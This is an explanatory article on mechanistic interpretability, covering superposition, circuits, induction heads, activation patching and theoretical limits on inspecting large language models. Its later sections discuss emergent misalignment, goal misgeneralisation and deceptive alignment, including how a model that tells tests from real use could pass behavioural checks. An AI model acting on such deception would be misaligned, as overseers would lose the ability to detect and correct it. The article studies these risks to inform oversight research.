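# Unknown internal structure in large AI models and the limits it sets on alignment and oversight

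## How structure forms in a trained network without anyone designing it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. The people who build one know its construction in full detail but cannot explain how it does most of what it does. This is because they design the network and its training process, but the training sets the numbers.

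Developers choose a network's architecture (which arithmetic operations it performs, and in what order), its training data and its objective, which for a language model starts out as predicting the next word. They also choose the algorithm that sets the network's weights, or parameters, but not the values it arrives at. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance. They start with random ones and run the prediction task trillions of times, and after each attempt the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely. Trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, to use two examples from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, without anyone entering those facts by hand.

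Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the field that tries to work out which mechanisms networks learn in training. They write that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Such mechanisms are "emergent" in the older sense, from the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and markets, where one can learn little about the whole by looking at the parts. CSET points out that every ability and internal property of a neural network is emergent in this sense. A newer usage was in print by 2021 and became widely known through a much-cited 2022 paper, mainly by researchers then at Google. It applies the word to abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and that seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably. Three-digit addition was a standard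 example. Stanford researchers replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring produces the jump, and that the improvement is smooth when each correct digit earns credit. CSET argues that the smooth measures came only after the jumps were known, and that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. This dispute is about how abilities grow with scale. Whichever side is right, networks contain emergent structure, meaning internal parts that training produced and no one specified, because a part can form gradually and still be unknown.

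### How text passes through a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that training has settled on for that token. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its results back in. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, so the update at layer $\ell$, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

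$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the stream vector at one position. Since everything is addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus every contribution made along the way.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. At position $i$, a head assigns a share $a_{ij}$ to that position and to each earlier one, with the shares summing to one, and then adds

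$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. A different learned matrix determines the shares. Where a head takes information from and what it copies are therefore separate matters, and training settles both.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream vector $x$ and its input weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to get one number, $n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$. The block then adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. One can think of the input weights as a pattern detector and the output weights as what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.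 Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

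OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. In large models the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many neurons in the earlier layers as there are dimensions to carry their results.

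### Features, circuits and modules

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as neurons and attention heads, where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. In common usage, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a characteristic pattern across many numbers. Some authors instead use "feature" for a single number in a layer's output, and Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's most significant open questions.

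Many neurons appear not to stand for a single feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that look unrelated to the observer. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an often-cited image-recognition model that fired both for foxes' faces and for the fronts of cars. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

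A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an unusually clean example. In Python code, a string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, then cut one down to the smallest set of parts that could still choose the right closing mark. Two neurons in the earliest layer produce one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. An attention operation in a much later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works with the rest of the model removed, and deleting its few connections makes the model fail. Ordinary models are far more tangled, and even in these simplified ones large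 parts of the computation remain uninterpreted.

A module is a larger group of parts with a common function. *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues, 2022), a literature survey, singled out the lack of research on how modules form in language models.

Structure that nobody designed is still orderly. Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small transformers. A model with no layers can use only the current token, so at best it learns which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"). Models with two attention layers develop "induction heads", which never appear in one-layer models. These attention heads account for the small models' ability to use earlier text to improve predictions of later text. Researchers have since found induction heads in much larger models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language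 Models* (2026) lists other types they have found, such as "successor heads", which handle ordered sequences.

The timing is fairly regular too. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, cites earlier work in which several kinds of circuit formed after 2 billion to 10 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small models trained from different random seeds and found very similar large-scale organisation in all of them, although one structure went through different stages of development in two of the four. This regularity gives researchers some hope that what they learn about one network will apply to others.

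### Readable weights, unknown function

Anyone who has a model's files can read every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still aren't an explanation. The opacity that matters for oversight is not knowing what the parts of a model do, even though every weight is open to inspection.

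Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, and adjusting all the matrices that interact with it to match, would change the numbers in the stream but not the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything on its own. Neurons can't be freely rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be independently meaningful, though this doesn't establish that they are.

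Redundancy is another obstacle. Researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing. They have also seen what Quanta Magazine describes as self-repair, in which other components take over the function of one that the experimenter has switched off. A mechanism may also be one that no person would have thought to look for. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) learned a method based on Fourier transforms when it could have used ordinary carrying. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

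### Four ways unknown structure weakens oversight

Oversight means checking and correcting a model by testing its behaviour, reading its output and reasoning, and inspecting its internals. Its most obvious weakness is that people don't test for capabilities they don't suspect. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that users and creators routinely discover capabilities in a large model, including problematic ones, years after its training. For instance, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, so tests done before anyone knew this understate what the model can do. CSET concludes that evaluations can usually show that a capability is present but can't show that it is absent.

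Two mechanisms can give the same answers in a test and different answers elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were also tested on whether they could recognise that a sentence does not imply the version with its subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the split on a harder set of sentences of this general kind. The more successful copies used syntax, while the others relied on something close to an unordered bag of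 words, a difference that the standard scores did not reveal.

BERT is old and small, but the reasoning does not depend on that. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that networks produced by two different search methods can draw exactly the same image with radically different internals. More encouragingly, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found across five tasks that internal features that causally contributed to a model's answers predicted its correctness on unfamiliar inputs more reliably than features that did not. If this holds at scale, it is one of the best practical reasons to look inside a model.

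A further weakness is that developers keep training models after the first round, and training can change a part nobody is watching. The best-known example is "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads a model to behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after such fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, as one would expect if training had changed something the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

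The side effect is real, but it is unclear how robust it is, and claims about its permanence or cause deserve caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data, and traced one of its own results largely to the length of the responses in the training set. The internal signals it tracked during training also did not reliably coincide with the change in behaviour, which is a bigger problem for overseers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still leaves open why narrow data generalises so broadly.

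Finally, failing to find a structure in a model does not show that it is absent. Sharkey and colleagues give an example from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text did. An inspector with the wrong dictionary would find no sign of refusal in a model that regularly refuses. Because of self-repair, switching off a part and seeing no change also doesn't prove that the part was idle. More generally, a correct description of each part need not cover what the parts do in combination. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this worry in the Hindustan Times article with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects might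 belong to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

Inspections can also seem to find learned structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which conventional statistics showed apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Researchers therefore need to test a finding against randomly initialised networks before giving it much weight.

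### Searching with and without a hypothesis

Whether an inspection can reveal something unexpected depends on how it starts. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish looking for "network components for given roles" from finding the roles of the components a network has. In the first, hypothesis-led approach, the researcher names a property in advance and tests whether the model represents it. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations. A probe for deception may work well, but it won't detect any other danger. Probes also detect only correlation. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher needs an intervention, which means changing an internal part while the model runs and observing the effect on its behaviour.

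In an open-ended search, researchers first break the network or its activations into pieces, then work out what each piece does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish methods that take a concept as input from methods that return concepts as output. They use this distinction to explain seemingly conflicting results on sparse autoencoders. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on an autoencoder's entries did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. But autoencoders did well on open questions, such as which concepts predict that readers will engage with a headline. They argue that autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts but poor for detecting known ones.

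The argument is persuasive, but it uses "unknown" in a narrow sense. Peng and colleagues mean a concept that the researcher could not have specified beforehand but may recognise at once when it turns up. Someone still has to describe each piece and check the description, and a piece that matches no human concept could end up with a wrong label or none.

Apart from some limits that can be proved mathematically, how much either kind of search misses has to be learned from evidence. That evidence comes from small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, partial decompositions of large models, readings of single neurons, and experiments on the internal states of released models. In audits of models with deliberately planted behaviour, researchers can also check findings against a known answer. Developers' own investigations and comparisons across model sizes provide evidence on whether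 the methods keep up with the systems now in use.

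## Theoretical limits on finding unknown structure

Some of the difficulty of inspecting a neural network comes from poor tools, and better tools will reduce it. There are several arguments that part of the difficulty would remain even with better tools, because of how networks store information, how many explanations fit the same network, or how long a search must take. All of these arguments rest on assumptions, and people often think they prove more than they do.

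### Storing more features than dimensions

If a network gave every feature its own neuron, an inspector could in principle examine the neurons one at a time. Superposition would rule that out, because features with overlapping directions have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks that store features this way and worked out when doing so improves performance.

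Their model squeezes a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover the list. The features are artificial. Each value $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high $S$ means rare features. The compressed and recovered versions are

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the biases $b$ shift each output up or down. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the loss

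$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

in which the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. The loss then behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the right-hand sum is interference, the loss from letting their directions overlap. A linear model does best by giving the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the others.

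The ReLU lets features share a dimension with less interference because it sets negative values to zero. Suppose a model stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. When only one is present, the ReLU removes the spurious negative signal on the other, and the model recovers the input perfectly. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the model loses both. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, and many features of language seem to be rare; most tokens, in Elhage and colleagues' example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

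When a model has two dimensions to represent five features, what it learns depends on how rare the features are. When they are common, the model gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. If the five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues get a regular pentagon, in which each feature has the equivalent of two-fifths of a dimension.

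The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, an overlap of about 0.31, and 144 degrees from the other two, an overlap of about −0.81. If one feature is active at full strength, and ignoring biases, the model outputs 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and 0 for the other two, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Giving two features their own dimensions would mean no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the three left out, which averages 0.6. Arranging four features in two opposite pairs and leaving out the fifth gives an average of 0.2, so the pentagon is only slightly better. Training reduces the pentagon's error further with a slightly negative bias, which removes some of the noise.

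This calculation assumes that features are active one at a time. When each of the five is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each were active half the time.

Those collisions can mislead anyone who reads activations. If two features that aren't neighbours are both active at full strength, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along the feature between them. The model then outputs 0.19 for each of the two features that are present and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. An inspector who sees only the activation can't tell which features are present, because the middle feature alone, moderately active, would produce the same activation.

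In $d$ dimensions only $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. If directions are picked at random by setting each coordinate to either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, the chance that two of them overlap by more than $\varepsilon$, positively or negatively, is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are therefore sets of about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions in which no pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$. With the pentagon's overlap of 0.31 as the limit, a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at least 23 billion directions. With a limit of 0.1, a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for at least 72 billion. Doubling the number of dimensions squares these lower bounds.

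The calculation gives the room available for features, but a trained model may use very little of it. Small overlaps between features also add up when many are active at once. Elhage and colleagues put the features into the data by hand and mostly tested whether a network could store them. They also showed that a network can compute with overlapping features, but they showed this only for a few simple cases, such as taking an absolute value. They suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model ("too elegant to be true") and thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The hypothesis is still disputed and was challenged again in 2026.

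Nor does a polysemantic neuron prove that a network is short of space. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

and a neuron that tracks $x+y$ will then respond whenever either number is large. To an observer who thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$, it looks like a neuron with two unrelated jobs. In the same way, a neuron may track a single concept that the observer has never met.

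Superposition doesn't make features impossible to find, even if it is common in large models. Compressed sensing can often recover a compressed vector if the original had few nonzero entries, which is also the condition that makes superposition worthwhile. The problem for an overseer is that nobody knows the features' directions in advance or how many there are, and the size of the activation vector no longer usefully limits the number. A researcher who has found a million features can't tell from the vector's size alone whether that is most of them or a small fraction.

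The arrangement can also change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features gradually rarer, the pentagon first stretched and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the model no longer represented the rare feature. If anything similar happens in large models, a map of a model's features could become inaccurate after a modest change in the data used for further training.

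### Several explanations for the same network

Even after an inspector has recovered all the parts of a network, there may be more than one account of what they do. For example, a tiny network can decide whether exactly one of two switches, $x$ and $y$, is on. One hidden neuron computes $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$, another computes $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, and the network answers yes if $p - 2q$ is greater than one half. One inspector might say that $p$ counts the switches that are on, and that the network subtracts two from the count if both are. Another might say that $p$ is a flag for "at least one is on", and that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Both accounts correctly predict the network's answer for every input, and they still do when the value of $p$ from one input is copied into another.

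One can reconcile the two here, since a flag is just a coarse count, but the general situation is worse. In a 2025 paper separate from the one on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms could match one network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity "identifiable" if enough data would settle its value. On this evidence, mechanistic explanations are not identifiable, at least under the criteria researchers currently use.

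A match between an algorithm and a network is weaker evidence when the criteria for matching are looser. To test for a match, a researcher maps the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, any circuit for a task counts as an implementation of the algorithm if any mapping is allowed, however convoluted. A match is therefore informative only if the researcher restricted the mapping beforehand.

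Someone who wants to predict or adjust a model's behaviour can use any explanation that works, even if others fit equally well. Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for an overseer, because two explanations may give the same predictions on every input tested so far but different ones on some unusual input, and that input may be the one that matters. An explanation that fits well can still be useful, but the fit is weak evidence that it is correct until someone has looked for rival explanations and tested the cases where their predictions differ.

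Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by comparing models instead of explaining them. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, but their test doesn't require writing down either interpretation. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no causal role in the task, and check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models work the same way, each should be closer about half the time. The score runs from 0, when a model's own variant is always closer, to 1, when there is no detectable difference.

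The researchers first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms.

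They then compared language models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits what earlier studies found by tracing the circuits. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million. If this worked in general, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one.

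But the test depended on earlier studies, which Sun and Toneva used to identify the components outside the circuit so that they could make the variants. A match on one type of sentence also doesn't establish what else the larger model contains. Their mathematical bounds have a similar gap. If two models' representations differ by more than certain error terms, their interpretations must differ too. But similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only up to a margin, which grows with the variety of networks that fit each interpretation, so there is almost no guarantee for an interpretation as loose as "it predicts the next word".

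### The cost of a search

A network with 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets of neurons, and each subset is a candidate circuit. A search method could still be fast if it didn't have to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether such a method can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks of the kind found in every transformer layer.

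One of their problems is to take a network, one input and a size limit, and find a set of neurons within that limit that produces the same output as the full network for that input when all other neurons are removed. They prove that this is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, in this case by running the circuit once, but no known method always finds one without the running time exploding as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be roughly the smallest.

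Finding a circuit is harder if it has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that it matches on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit agrees with the model on the researchers' dataset but fails outside it. This harder version of the problem is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer wants to know what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

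Other searches are quick. A researcher who supplies one set of inputs that contain a concept and another set that don't can easily find every neuron that responds strongly to all of the first set and none of the second. It is also easy to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Start with the whole network and remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before that change still worked, and it needed the neuron that was removed next. It may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which deletes components whose removal makes little difference, solves this easier problem. That would explain why it often gives interesting results, and why its circuits can be too big or fail on new inputs.

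These are worst-case results. If the standard conjecture about NP-complete problems is right, no fast method works on every network, but trained networks are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible networks and could be much easier. Solvers already work reasonably well in practice for the best-known NP-complete problem, finding values that make a logical formula true, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing them for the single-input problem. They accept that training might produce helpful structure, but say that the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits. This seems a bit quick, because a method can do badly for reasons unrelated to computational hardness. More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for exceptions by pursuing automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

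An overseer also rarely needs the smallest circuit, so a proof that it is hard to find may not matter much. Worst cases matter more when someone can choose them deliberately. Some deliberately inserted behaviours are provably hard to detect, but only experiments can show how often auditors find planted behaviours in practice.

### Predicting structure from training

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes prediction opacity, which is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network's predictions rely on, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training. It argues that learning opacity makes it hard to work out from the training process what a finished network must contain. Developers have the code, the data and all the settings, and can watch every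 weight change, but they still can't say in advance what sort of training run a given setup will produce.

Stein and Raidl trace this to properties that training shares with complex natural systems. One is sensitivity to starting conditions. A standard example is the rule $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$, a simple model of population growth. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. In neural networks, the recipe for drawing the random initial weights matters most. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to learn a classification task at all under one recipe but succeeded under another that differed in a single parameter.

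Feedback is another. Each training step changes a weight $w_i$ by

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i - \epsilon\, g_i(w)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $g_i(w)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The slope depends on all the other weights in the network. So every weight influences how every other weight will change, and there is no simple causal chain to follow. Stein and Raidl suggest that this is one reason why researchers lack a workable theory of training for realistic networks and have to run experiments and generalise from them, with all the usual problems of statistical inference.

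Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In a case that Stein and Raidl discuss, researchers changed one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The resulting network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images, which no one could have predicted by looking at the two datasets.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be a different learning process. This goes further than their argument supports, because they discuss only feed-forward networks trained on labelled examples and leave open whether sensitivity to data prevents general explanations of learning. Weather is chaotic too, but climate scientists can still say a good deal about averages. Regularities in how circuits form, such as the very similar organisation of small language models trained from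 different random seeds, suggest that some coarse features of the outcome are predictable even when the weights aren't. Stein and Raidl think finding the right level of coarseness might be a promising route.

Learning opacity does not prevent anyone from understanding a finished network, just as one can understand a machine without knowing how its inventor came up with it. But for now, it means that a developer can't certify a model by pointing to a sound training recipe and has to examine the trained model itself.

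### A learned part with its own goal

The structures discussed so far could all be harmless. The worry about learned optimisation is that training might produce a part of the model that pursues the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. Training is a search of this kind through possible weights, and it might settle on weights that carry out another search, since searching is a good general way to solve problems. The paper calls the resulting optimiser a "mesa-optimizer".

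The inner objective may differ from the one used in training, because training rewards behaviour and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers train an agent to leave mazes, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. An agent that seeks exits and an agent that seeks green arrows would do equally well. If the arrow is then moved away from the exit, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the arrow instead. Unlike in an ordinary failure, the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

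Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A system might behave well in training because doing so protects a different goal from being trained away. They argue that the system would need an objective that extends beyond the current training step, some understanding of the training process, and an expectation that the pressure to conform will eventually end. They establish that such a system is possible and coherent, but not how likely training is to produce one. Sceptics usually doubt that training would favour a unified internal search over a large collection of rules of thumb.

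Behavioural tests can't cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens. If $n$ randomly chosen tests turn up no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be about three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a model handling a billion requests daily. This bound holds only if the tests come from the same mix of situations as actual use. The arrow-seeking agent would pass any number of tests in mazes of the original kind, and a deceptive system that could tell tests from real use would also pass its tests.

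Better evidence would come from changing the situation so that the suspected goals would lead to different behaviour, as when someone moves the arrow. If the system then competently pursued the wrong thing, that would show that the goal had generalised badly, but not that the system contains a search, because a set of learned habits ("turn towards green") could have the same effect. To show that there is a search, researchers would have to find representations of several options and something that scores them, and show that the scores determine what the system does. The most convincing test would be to change one internal representation of a goal. If that redirected the system's behaviour sensibly across many unfamiliar situations, the result would be hard to explain by habits alone.

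Evidence that no such part exists is much harder to get. Explaining how a model does one task does not rule out other machinery that was inactive during that task. To rule out a learned search, researchers would have to explain nearly all of the model's computation, and so far that is realistic only in very small networks.

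## Small networks whose mechanisms have been reverse-engineered

In 2022 and early 2023, researchers published accounts of three mechanisms that transformers had learned in training, without anyone designing them. One continues repeated text, another adds numbers, and the third picks which of two people a sentence should name next. These are still the field's standard examples. The accounts were detailed enough for other people to check part by part, and later work has confirmed some parts and corrected others.

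### Removing parts and copying activations

All three studies depend on interventions. The simplest is ablation, which removes one part's contribution by overwriting its output while the network processes a prompt. The experimenter then checks whether the answer changes. Overwriting with zeros is crude because later parts may depend on the signal's usual level, so many researchers use the part's average output over many inputs instead.

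Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but stops giving that answer when an experimenter ablates a certain layer. The answer depends on that layer, but the ablation doesn't show why. The layer might carry the identity of the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, or the fact that a place name should come next.

Activation patching can separate these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

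1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every layer or part of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if copying an activation changes the answer, that activation carries information about the landmark. Copying from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test for information about the language instead. Patching can't detect anything the two prompts share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not a part that represents the fact that the answer should be a country.

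A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis shows that the patched part may still matter, although *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, concludes that the relevant information must have been elsewhere. If the model needs two parts working together to produce "Paris", copying only one of them into the other run does nothing, but disrupting either one in the original "Paris" run would show that it matters. If either part is enough by itself, copying one across works, but disrupting one does nothing because the other still produces "Paris". Someone who patches in only one direction, one part at a time, can therefore miss parts that matter. The choice of metric or method can also change the conclusion, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in tests on models of up to 6 billion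 parameters.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most of the "in-context learning" in large models. The paper uses this term to mean that a model predicts later words in a text better than early ones, because it has more text to go on.

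The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. One example is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs". If each word is treated as one token, the earlier head copies information about every token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" records that the previous token was "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head matches it against these records, puts most of its attention on "Dursley" and makes that word more likely. The rule works whatever the words are, even on random tokens. The paragraph later mentions "Mrs Potter", which models predict worse once they have induction heads, because the rule favours "Dursley".

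Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it jumped to around 0.4 and stayed there, whatever the model's size. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. The exception was the one-layer model, which developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

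This timing could be coincidental, because models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that actually produce in-context learning. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to mix information about the previous token into each position, so that a head could match on it without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

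They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward blocks, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause, because attention and feed-forward blocks can interact. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and as few as 15 training snapshots for large models. Their evidence for large models was correlation and some striking examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens also tracked the matching words between English, French and German versions of a sentence.

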